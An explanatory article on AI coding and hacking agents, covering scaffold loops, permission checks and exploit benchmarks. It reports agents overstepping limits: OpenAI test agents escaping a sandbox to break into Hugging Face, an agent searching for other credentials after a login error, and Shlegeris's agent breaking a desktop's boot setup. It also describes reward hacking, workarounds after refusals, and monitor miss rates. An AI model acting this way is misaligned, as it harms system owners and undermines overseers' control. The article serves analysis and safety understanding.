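# AI agents that run their own output as commands: capability, misuse and responsibility when they cause harm

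## What are these agents, and what is the argument about?

An AI agent is a language model connected to an ordinary program that runs any commands in the text the model writes. The program returns the result of each command to the model, which then writes the next step. Companies use such agents to write software, administer servers and search for security flaws, so the program often holds passwords and can change or delete things that matter to people.

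In July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, and by the next day much of the press was using the word "rogue". Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune, in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, that the disclosure sounded closer to science fiction than to a technical report. The Wall Street Journal wrote of "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares". Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, quoted that line and disagreed. He argued that nothing had gone rogue and that a control program had executed the suggestions of an unpredictable text generator with nobody checking them.

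Experts were divided in a similar way. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, an Associated Press story, the social scientist Hannes Cools of the University of Amsterdam objected that switching off safeguards is a human decision and that the system had followed its prompt. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told the same agency that, as far as anyone could tell, the agent "did this hack all by itself". Both could be right, because Cools was talking about who set up the test and Shea-Blymyer about what happened once it was running. Much of the wider argument is also between people addressing these two different questions.

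### The machinery in plain terms

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to continue any text it receives plausibly, one word or piece of a word at a time. If it receives "The capital of France is", it produces "Paris". If it receives a request to list the files in a folder, it produces `ls`, which is a shell command, a line of text that tells an operating system to do something. Another shell command, `rm orders.txt`, deletes the file orders.txt. The computer runs a command the same way whether a person typed it or a program passed it along, so a system that only writes text can change files on a computer when a program passes its output along as commands.

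The ordinary program around the model, called the scaffold or harness, passes the model's output along to be run as commands. Papers use the two terms differently. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some authors use "scaffold" for what engineers assemble before a run and "harness" for the program that executes it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "harness" for the loop and "scaffold" for the access to tools. *SIA* (2026) treats the words as synonyms and has the most convenient definition: "every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than model output".

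Suppose a user asks what is in a folder. The scaffold sends the model the question and a list of available tools. The model writes a tool call, a piece of text in an agreed format, that requests `ls`. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the command and adds the resulting file names to the next prompt. The model then writes a sentence naming the files, but it never accesses the folder directly. *SkVM* (2026) describes the harness as sitting between the model and the operating environment for this purpose, and Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial products of this kind. Repeating these steps in a loop matters as much as running the commands, because it lets an agent try another approach after an error message. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the loop as the test of whether something counts as an agent.

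Since the commands are real, testers usually run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that execute whatever commands a model issues, such as one to edit a slide presentation. If an agent deletes every file in a sandbox, only copies are lost. Hacking tests in a sandbox are often capture-the-flag tasks. For example, an agent might receive a program with a known flaw and have to exploit it to read a secret string, called the flag. Producing the correct string shows that the break-in worked.

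Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from doing harm. They include refusals that developers train into the model, separate classifiers that screen requests and answers, and monitors that follow a run. Asking a public chatbot for a program that steals passwords will normally trigger one of them. Testers who want to know the most a model can do often switch safeguards off, because a refusal would hide the ability they are trying to measure. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged testing models with reduced refusals for hacking requests and without the usual classifiers. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the security specialist Joshua Saxe called that kind of testing "totally normal".

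How a model behaves in such a test depends heavily on its training. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt a task many times, score the attempts and adjust the model so that high-scoring kinds of output become more likely. A model learning to program might attempt thousands of exercises, each scored by automatic tests. The score may not fully measure what the designers wanted, so a model can get a high score in a way they did not intend, which is called reward hacking. In OpenAI's example, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the course. Finding the answer key to a hacking test would be another example.

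Investigators try to reconstruct such episodes from the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many current models write before acting. One agent in the July incident wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and, shortly afterwards, "Yet goal solution." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines chain of thought as a technique that can improve accuracy and indicate how a model arrived at its answer. That indication is imperfect, because the written reasons may not be what drove the action.

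### Four questions inside one

People who hear of an incident like this tend to ask whether it shows capability or misuse, meaning whether AI has become too powerful or somebody used it badly. This combines four separate questions: whether the system was able to do the harm, whether it was disposed to (that is, whether it tends to act that way in such situations), who gave it the opportunity, and whether any person intended the harm.

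METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses a similar list. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could begin running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, where "motive" covers only whether agents might attempt harmful actions and implies nothing about feelings. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small "rogue deployment" but lacked the means to make one highly robust. Because the report deals with agents acting without permission, it has no heading for a person who wants the harm. A list for incidents in general needs that fourth question.

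Ability and disposition are the easiest pair to confuse. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) distinguishes what models can do from what they tend to choose. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, built 5,874 test tasks to measure the tendency by itself. In each task, an agent has two tools that would both finish the job, one safe and the other carrying an explicit warning about its consequences. The safe tool then returns errors, while messages add pressure such as a shortage of time or money. The harmful tools are simulated, so choosing one takes no hacking skill. On the measure of how readily a model picks the harmful tool, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8%, and 59.3% when the same tool, with the same warning, had an innocent-sounding name. Across models, general capability had little to do with the score.

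Those models date from 2025, and the scenarios are artificial. *Instrumental Choices* cautions that models can reason about being tested, and that a role-play scenario may show a model going along with a fiction rather than a tendency that would appear in real work. The figures are therefore better evidence for the distinction than for a forecast of how any particular agent will behave.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models ability and disposition with different curves. In a standard model of ability, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is how sharply the chance changes around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For a disposition, the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling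 one, so success is likely only when the disposition is within a certain range. For example, given a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, a reckless system takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the $10. Both miss the even chance of $30, which pays the most on average. In experiments on six families of models, ability and disposition together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. Persistence may well work the same way, with too little making an agent abandon hard tasks and too much making it continue past the point where its user would have wanted it to stop.

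An invented case shows how the four answers differ. A small online shop has a live server, which holds customers' orders, and a test server for experiments. An employee asks an agent to tidy the test server. The scaffold has a password that works on both servers, and it runs commands without human approval. The model writes a delete command with the live server's address in it, and the scaffold runs the command, which deletes the orders.

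The agent was obviously able to delete the wrong server, and the shop wanted an agent that could delete things. A single run can't show whether it was disposed to make that mistake. If somebody replayed the job a hundred times on copies, it would be fair to call the mistake a slip if the agent deleted the wrong server once, and fairer to call it a tendency if it did so sixty times. The shop created the opportunity by putting a password for both machines within the agent's reach and requiring no confirmation. Nobody intended the harm, since the employee only wanted fewer old files.

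Suppose now that the replays did reveal a tendency to hit the wrong server. Changing the details shows that no answer settles the others:

| What changes | Able to delete? | Disposed to hit the wrong server? | Access to the live server? | Did a person intend it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Orders lost |
| A weaker model garbles every delete command | No | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing lost |
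| A more careful model checks the address and asks | Yes | No | Yes | No | Nothing lost |
| The password works only on the test server | Yes | Yes | No | No | Nothing lost |
| An employee with a grudge orders the live server wiped | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Orders lost on purpose |
| The same order goes to the more careful model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Orders lost on purpose, unless the model refuses |

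The employee with a grudge committed misuse by deliberately directing an agent to do harm. The original accident is harder to label. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, and a model that regularly deletes the wrong server fits that definition whether or not it has anything like a motive. The shop may also have been negligent, if a careful business would have kept the passwords apart. Both labels can apply, but to different parties. The developer trained the model, the deployer (the shop) gave it access, and the user (the employee) gave it the task.

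### Three readings of the same events

Most commentators on the Hugging Face break-in agree about ability and intent. The agents carried out the break-in, and OpenAI says "no human directed" their actions. Commentators disagree mainly about disposition and opportunity, and some find fault with both. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, argues that AI companies are responsible for what their models do and that the companies do not fully control them.

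On one view, the agent is an unpredictable tool. A language model generates likely next words, some of the resulting plans are strange, and a scaffold executes them just as it would sensible ones. Newport considers talk of malicious intent here nonsense and thinks the danger lies in running the plans without reading them. Eryk Salvaggio, in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, accepts that reinforcement learning has changed what models write, but says they still work by predicting the next word. Salvaggio calls a swarm of agents a "stochastic flock", meaning one model run many times, to avoid suggesting a mind.

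Others see a misaligned model, one that training has left with a tendency to pursue success by means its makers would forbid. Some object that the agent only did what it was told, but Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that misalignment was always going to work that way. He compares the thought experiment best known in the field, in which an AI told to make paperclips converts the whole world into them. Olle Häggström makes the same comparison in *Going rogue*. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying malicious goals.

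A third group blames people. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that OpenAI neglected basic engineering practices that would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomy or intent conveniently absolves the company. A commentary in Lawfare, a site on law and security, complained that OpenAI's disclosure admitted no negligence and also advertised the models' power. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, made a milder criticism in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace*, saying that people built a test that rewarded reaching an objective, relaxed the usual controls and underestimated how well the model would find an unexpected way through.

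## How does a scaffold turn a model's text into executed commands?

Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, reduces an agent's loop to three steps, "Ask → Act → Report". The core of a working agent is not much more complicated. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, presents Ark, a small agent for teaching and research whose loop takes 18 lines of code. With a small OpenAI model, Ark solved eight of ten programming tasks, using about seven tool calls per task. The whole test cost less than 50 cents.

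In outline, such a loop looks like this:

```
transcript = [rules, tool_list, task]
for step in 1 to MAX_STEPS:
    if too_long(transcript):
        transcript = summarise(transcript)
    reply = model(transcript)
    transcript.append(reply)
    call = find_tool_call(reply)
    if call is none:
        return reply            # a final answer, so stop
    if permitted(call):         # rules, a classifier or a person
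        result = execute(call)
    else:
        result = "Permission denied"
    transcript.append(result)
return "Step limit reached"
```

### From prompt to result

The first line assembles the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the parts of the prompt for OpenAI's Codex: general instructions to the model, tool definitions, a description of the sandbox and of when to ask for permission, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and, last, the user's request. The user may type one sentence, but the model receives it after several hundred lines that the user never sees.

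The model's reply may be an ordinary answer, or it may contain a tool call such as `{"tool": "shell", "command": "ls"}`. The command has not run yet. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *How coding agents work* that the next step is probably just a pattern match that extracts the tool's name and arguments.

Models sometimes get the format wrong. Ark asks once for a correction and gives up if the second attempt is also invalid. Incomplete commands are more dangerous than garbled ones. If a model reaches its output limit partway through a command to delete the folder `old/tmp`, the shortened text may be a valid command to delete `old`. The agent Pi therefore discards every tool call in a reply that hit the limit, as Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues found in *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents.

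If the tool call passes the permission check, the scaffold gives the command to the operating system, which runs it with the scaffold's rights. A scaffold started from a user's account can normally read, change and delete anything that user can, unless a sandbox restricts it. The scaffold then appends the command's output, including error messages, to the transcript and starts the next round.

The loop normally ends when the model writes a reply without a tool call. Because that depends on what the model writes, many scaffolds also set a fixed limit on the number of turns. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, stops after 100 turns by default, and the agent Hermes allows 90. Pi and OpenCode, two other open-source agents, have no default limit.

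Suppose an employee of the online shop asks an agent how many orders came in during May. The run might go like this:

| Command in the model's reply | Text the scaffold appends |
|---|---|
| `wc -l orders_may.csv` | `wc: orders_may.csv: No such file or directory` |
| `ls` | `orders-2026-05.csv  returns.csv` |
| `wc -l orders-2026-05.csv` | `413 orders-2026-05.csv` |
| `head -n 1 orders-2026-05.csv` | `order_id,customer,total` |
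| None. The reply is "412 orders came in during May." | Nothing, because the loop ends |

The command `wc -l` counts the lines in a file. The model guessed the first file name, and the error message made it likely that the model would write a command to list the folder next. The listing contained the right name. The fourth command showed that the first line of the file holds column headings, so the answer is 412, not 413.

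The scaffold needs no special code to deal with missing files, because the error message is just more text for the model to continue. This is very useful, but it works the same way for deliberate restrictions. If a command returns "Permission denied", the model may continue by trying another route.

### The same loop since 2022

The design is usually named after *ReAct* (2022), a paper in which Yao and colleagues combined reasoning and acting by prompting a model to alternate between "thoughts", which had no effect outside the text, and actions, which returned an observation for the model to use. The tasks included answering questions, checking facts and playing text games, so a bad action did little harm.

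AutoGPT, an open-source program released in spring 2023, applied a similar loop to open-ended goals. The user stated a goal, and OpenAI's GPT-4 broke it into smaller tasks and worked through them. The program attracted enormous attention but often got stuck repeating itself. By the time Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex that April, models were much better at writing and correcting code.

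The loop itself has changed little. Valente compared Ark with Codex and OpenCode and found that all three use a simple loop in which the model's output determines each action. Developers have added much around this loop. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that goes through six phases in every round, including a check on the transcript's length and a self-critique before acting.

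An agent can be capable without most of this. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the results reported for Mini-SWE-agent, a research program of about 100 lines, on a standard test of software repair are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The comparison is rough because the results come from different models and dates, but it suggests that the model supplies most of the skill and that much of the extra code is there for safety, recovery from failures and control of costs.

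### The transcript is the agent's only record

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold has to resend the whole transcript each time. The total text sent therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the final transcript contains 100,000 tokens, but the scaffold has sent about five million. Bolin explains that Codex keeps the beginning of each prompt unchanged so that OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation. Some scaffolds also save notes from one session for the next, but these notes reach the model only as text in a prompt.

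An instruction can influence an agent's next command only if it is in the current prompt, so an agent that appears to remember an instruction has it in that prompt. But a mistaken assumption from the third step may still be in the prompt at the three-hundredth, and the agent's earlier steps can affect its later behavior.

Transcripts can't grow forever, because every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can process at once. When a transcript gets close to the limit, most scaffolds have a model summarise it and continue from the summary, a process developers call compaction. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares 13 open-source agents, of which only mini-SWE-agent had no method for managing long transcripts. It crashes when its transcript outgrows the window.

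A summary saves space by leaving out parts of the transcript, which may include information the agent needs. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks Codex to fix an error in a program. The agent reads the file, edits it and runs the tests, and the long test output triggers a summary. The agent may be unable to finish the repair if the summary omits the details of a failed test, or may lose track of what it was repairing if the summary omits the original request. The full transcript usually remains on disk, but the scaffold no longer sends it to the model.

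The summariser has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what later steps will need. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a known problem in communication theory. Alice has all the information and sends Bob one message of limited length, which he must use to answer a question she did not know when she wrote it. The shortest summary that is enough to answer a given set of questions, within a given error rate, is exactly as long as the shortest message that would let Bob answer them equally well. For some sets of questions, therefore, any summariser will lose something important.

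They also tested a real system, Anthropic's compaction service. They gave it a list of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether a particular item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were wrong nearly as often as random guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure designed for this kind of question, did far better at the same size. Few programming jobs depend on recalling 15,000 arbitrary items, so the test gives little indication of how often ordinary summaries fail. But a single omission can cause damage, for example if the summary leaves out the instruction not to touch the live server. After compacting, Codex displays a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

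Another way to keep a transcript short is to give part of the job to a sub-agent, which is a new run of the loop with its own transcript. An agent looking for a bug might start a sub-agent to search 200 files. The file contents go into the sub-agent's transcript, and the main one gets only a short report. Nine of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues studied can use sub-agents.

Scaffolds differ in how much a sub-agent receives at the start. Codex can pass on the whole conversation or only the latest part, while Hermes starts the sub-agent with a fresh conversation and a stated goal. In a fresh conversation, the sub-agent does not receive any restriction the user mentioned earlier unless the main agent's model writes it into the new instructions.

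### Where a person can say no

Some of an agent's rules are only text in its prompt, while others are built into the program. Ark's prompt forbids changing a file that the agent has not read, a rule Valente added after noticing the model do this. Ark also works on a temporary copy of the user's project, and its tools for reading files reject any location outside that copy. The model can write a command that breaks either kind of rule, but the program will refuse only commands that break the rules built into it.

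The scaffold also contains the permission check, the only point in the loop where a person can refuse a particular command before it runs. Scaffolds usually sort tool calls into those they run immediately, those they first show to the user for approval, and those they always refuse. For example, a rule might allow `git status`, which only displays information about a project, but require approval for `git push`, which uploads changes.

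Designers disagree about how strict the check should be. Hermes blocks a dozen kinds of catastrophic command, such as reformatting a disk, even when the user has switched approvals off. Pi's built-in tools run commands with all the user's permissions and no approval step. According to its documentation, a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The warning is fair, but users then have to add whatever protection the job needs.

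Approving every command is tedious and removes much of the benefit of an agent that can work alone. In *Designing agentic loops*, Willison (2025) calls running with everything approved in advance "YOLO mode", and considers it very dangerous but also the way to get the most productive results. Newport's description of a loop in which nobody supervises the steps fits this mode, but not Claude Code's default settings, which require approval before it runs commands or changes files, although users accept 93% of the requests.

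Anthropic has since added a setting in which a second model replaces the human approver. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit them inside the project without this model's approval. For most other actions, the second model receives the user's messages and the proposed tool call and judges whether the user authorised the action. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to approve a bad command.

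After a refusal, the run continues. The scaffold adds the refusal to the transcript as the result of the tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the scaffold stops and consults the user. It also checks tasks before they reach sub-agents. A sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so any task in its transcript looks as though the user had authorised it.

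In Anthropic's tests, the second model blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, without mentioning overwriting the project's history. Anthropic recommends the setting over having no checks, but warns against using it to replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

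### How small risks add up

Suppose that each action by an unattended agent has a 0.1% chance of being a destructive mistake. This is an invented figure, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose also that the mistakes are independent, so that one makes another neither more nor less likely. If p is the chance of a mistake per action and n is the number of actions, the chance of at least one mistake is

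1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If each action an agent takes is 99.9% likely to be safe, the agent has about a 63% chance of doing some damage in 1,000 actions. The chance is about 10% for 100 actions and 95% for 3,000. To keep it to 1% over 1,000 actions, the error rate would have to be about one in 100,000. A check that missed 17% of the dangerous actions, as Anthropic's did, would reduce the chance of damage over 1,000 actions from 63% to about 16%.

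One misunderstanding can produce many mistakes, so real mistakes are not independent. Suppose the agent performs the 1,000 actions in ten sessions of 100. In one session out of every hundred, it confuses the live server with the test server, and ten of its commands do damage. The average is still one destructive action per thousand, but the chance of any damage over the ten sessions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Accidents are rarer than in the first calculation, but each involves ten destructive actions instead of one.

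The danger also varies by action, from listing a folder, which is almost harmless, to deleting one. Actions taken after a failure may be especially risky, because the model could try a workaround. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Agents can also get stuck repeating a failed step, and several scaffolds can detect this. Gemini CLI stops after five identical tool calls, and OpenCode asks the user what to do after three.

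Feedback helps agents correct their mistakes. Willison observes that agents running in a loop can usually recover from their first mistakes, as the agent in the example did after guessing the wrong file name. Aider, another coding agent, checks each edit for errors and by default sends problems back to the model up to three times. These corrections are a large part of why the loop is useful, and a calculation that treats every mistake as final would make agents look much worse than they are.

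However, an agent can only use feedback to correct a mistake that leaves some sign. When Ark renamed a function throughout a small program, it missed one place that used the old name. The program passed all the tests available to the agent, and Valente discovered the problem only with a hidden set of tests. A command that deletes the wrong folder also usually finishes without an error message. Even if the agent notices a few steps later, it can't restore the files unless somebody kept a copy.

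### The desktop that would not boot

In 2024, an agent written by Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, made his desktop computer unusable. The scaffold was a few hundred lines of Python. It let Anthropic's Claude write shell commands, ran them on his laptop and returned the output, according to Thomas Claburn's report in The Register, which Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* quotes.

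Shlegeris asked the agent to connect to his desktop using SSH, a standard way of running commands on another computer, but he did not know the desktop's address on the local network. The first attempt failed, so the agent ran commands to search the network until it found the desktop and connected. The agent needed no password because the laptop had a digital key that the desktop accepted. The account had administrator rights.

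Shlegeris told The Register that he had expected the agent to stop once it found the desktop, and that he had walked away and forgotten it was running. Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode* reproduces his post about what he found ten minutes later. The agent had looked around the system and started upgrading software, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. When the upgrade was slow, it investigated why. The upgrade eventually finished, but the machine did not have the new kernel, so the agent edited the settings of the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. Shlegeris wrote that at this point he was "amused enough to just let it continue," but the computer no longer booted.

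The agent used only the rights that the account already had, although Slashdot's headline makes it sound as though it had gained new powers. It is harder to explain why the agent continued after completing the task. One Slashdot reader pointed to Shlegeris's standing instructions, which said that the agent did not need to ask before installing software. According to the same reader, they also told it that "if there's a way to continue without user assistance, just continue". When the agent logged in, the desktop displayed a notice that 227 updates were available. The scaffold would have added that notice to the transcript, where it could easily have made an upgrade seem like the next step.

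Another reader suspected that the original request had dropped out of the context window. That can happen in a home-made scaffold, but the reader offered no evidence that it had happened here, and the standing instructions explain the behaviour well enough. Shlegeris still hadn't asked for the upgrade. He had asked for a connection, and the scaffold had no rule to end the run once the agent made one. The scaffold also ran commands without waiting for approval, so he had no real chance to refuse anything until he returned to the laptop, and he then let the agent carry on.

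## Why do language models write hacking commands?

A scaffold runs the commands a model writes, so an agent's ability to break into a computer comes mostly from the model's training. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from a huge collection, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and complete tasks, largely through reinforcement learning. Both stages add to its hacking skill, and safeguards limit how much of that skill an ordinary user can use.

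### How a model learns to hack

The public web contains a lot of writing about breaking into computers. Security firms publish analyses of software flaws, researchers post working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), and capture-the-flag competitors explain their solutions step by step. A typical write-up gives a command, its output, and then the next command with a sentence about why the author chose it. An agent's transcript has almost the same layout. If a transcript looks like the first half of such a write-up, the next step of the attack is a likely continuation.

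Administrators and intruders use many of the same commands, so much of the text that teaches a model to write hacking commands isn't about hacking. Reading a configuration file or checking which account a program runs under is routine maintenance, and Shlegeris's agent searched a network only to find his desktop. A model trained only on legitimate advice about running servers could still write many of the commands used in a break-in.

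Written accounts of exploits teach a model only part of the skill, because exploits usually fail the first few times and people who publish their solutions tend to leave the failures out. Models get practice through reinforcement learning, in which they run commands on thousands of coding and security tasks and training reinforces whatever got them past the error messages. A scoring program that checks only the outcome, such as whether a flag is correct, will reward any method that produces that outcome.

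Safeguards block the use of this skill but don't remove it. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 898 tasks that require turning a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's agents were taking the ExploitGym test when they broke into Hugging Face. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks with OpenAI's safety filters off, and the same model solved none with the default filters on. The filters stopped 88.2% of its runs before the first tool call, and the other runs never got beyond exploring.

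Refusals that developers train into a model are harder to switch off than filters, because they are part of the model. Even in the unfiltered runs, GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 declined 23. Scores from unfiltered tests overstate what customers could get, since customers use the model with its filters on. The scores are a better guide to what somebody could do after getting around the filters.

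An open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, may have no filter to bypass, since the user decides whether to run one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes how British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking, but its safeguards did not block attempts to develop exploits. Moonshot tried a different approach with the next version.

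### What happened when Moonshot removed the hacking material

Kimi K3.1 Pro became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as Moonshot increased its post-training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data, which developers use between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning itself. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, although training it on security tasks seems fairly close to that.

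The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed the security material from both places and kept the general coding tasks. Moonshot then compared this model with one trained with that material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. An agent received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the agent chose.

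*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the new version trained on everything solved 90.5%, and the released model solved 81%. Removing some of the training data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still scored 48 points higher than K3, about five-sixths of the 57-point gain made by the version trained on everything.

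General coding practice is the obvious explanation for the remaining hacking skill. Exploiting a flaw requires reading unfamiliar code closely, working out what the program will do with strange input, and trying again after a crash. Ordinary debugging gives practice in all three. If this is right, a developer can't remove much hacking skill without also making the model a worse programmer, which few developers would accept.

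According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3, so anything K3 learned about security in pretraining was already in the model when Moonshot began removing material. The experiment therefore shows that removing the material late leaves a very capable model, but it can't show how well a model would hack if it had never read about hacking. Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing an open model that pushed hacking ability beyond what already existed. Constantin notes that, by Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test.

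### Is it recall or skill?

A model that reproduces a published exploit is copying in the ordinary sense. Applying a known technique to an unfamiliar program takes skill, and most human security specialists do this for a living. Finding a technique that nobody has published is much rarer. The Kimi figures don't distinguish between these three, because a high score could come from any mixture of them. ExploitGym's design makes it more informative.

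Wang and colleagues took their 898 flaws from real software: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 from the Linux kernel. For each one, an agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. Triggering a flaw may only crash a program. The agent had two hours to turn the crash into control of the program and prove it by retrieving a flag. The environment generated a new flag each time, so no model could have memorised it.

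Retrieving the flag was not enough to count as a success. A second agent, acting as a judge, read the record of each run to check that the attack had used the intended flaw and had not simply reproduced a public exploit. The main runs took place with standard defences disabled, and the researchers then repeated the successful ones with the defences enabled. These are the results, published in May 2026:

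| Model | Flags retrieved | Solved using the intended flaw | Still solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Some of this could still be recall. Many of the kernel tasks came from a Google programme that publishes working exploits with detailed explanations, and a judge reading a transcript would probably not notice a model rewriting one of these from memory. But most of the other tasks had no complete solution available to copy. The length of the runs also suggests that the models were working out solutions. Mythos Preview's successful runs averaged 55 minutes and about 225 calls to the model, and given six hours, it kept solving new tasks well after the second hour.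 Opus 4.6 solved almost nothing new after the first 30 minutes.

One attack built by GPT-5.4 is hard to explain as copying. The agent was given a five-line input that crashed a developers' version of Chrome's JavaScript engine but caused only a harmless error in the ordinary version. An automated system had reported the flaw in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's training data ends. The agent worked out why the developers' version crashed, found a related input that affected the ordinary version, and built a complete attack from it. The researchers had switched off the browser's usual defences, and the attack stopped working when they switched them back on.

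The first two columns of figures differ because the agents sometimes exploited a flaw other than the one in the task. GPT-5.5 retrieved 90 flags this way, and Mythos Preview 69. Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the intended one. Less often, it concluded that the intended flaw was useless and searched the program for another. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign of ability, but acknowledge that a model may already know of flaws in old versions of software. It is also a mild example of an agent reaching the goal by a route its instructions had not described.

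ExploitGym mostly shows models applying known kinds of attack to programs they had not seen attacked in that way. Security researchers had already published several of the methods that agents used to get past the standard defences. The best example of a result that no training text contained comes from mathematics.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message came from its supposed sender. Its designers intended it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that cut HAWK's effective key size in half. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*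 (2026) confirms that some of the scheme's designers work there and says that AI helped find the weakness.

HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice if they could find it efficiently. Nobody had established whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that could be found this way until Claude found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and no product used HAWK.

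The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several agents ran at once in a sandbox, with mathematical software and access to published papers, and began with a long review of the literature. One agent considered the crucial idea and rejected it as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. The researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but didn't specialise in this kind of cryptography, mostly advised on organising the project. The agents learned from published papers where a weakness might be, but the weakness they found was new. Anthropic could check it by running the attack.

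The HAWK work shows that a language model can do more than reassemble attacks that people have already written down. But it was a supervised project in mathematics, and it would be wrong to infer from it that agents that break into companies generally use original ideas, since most of them don't need any.

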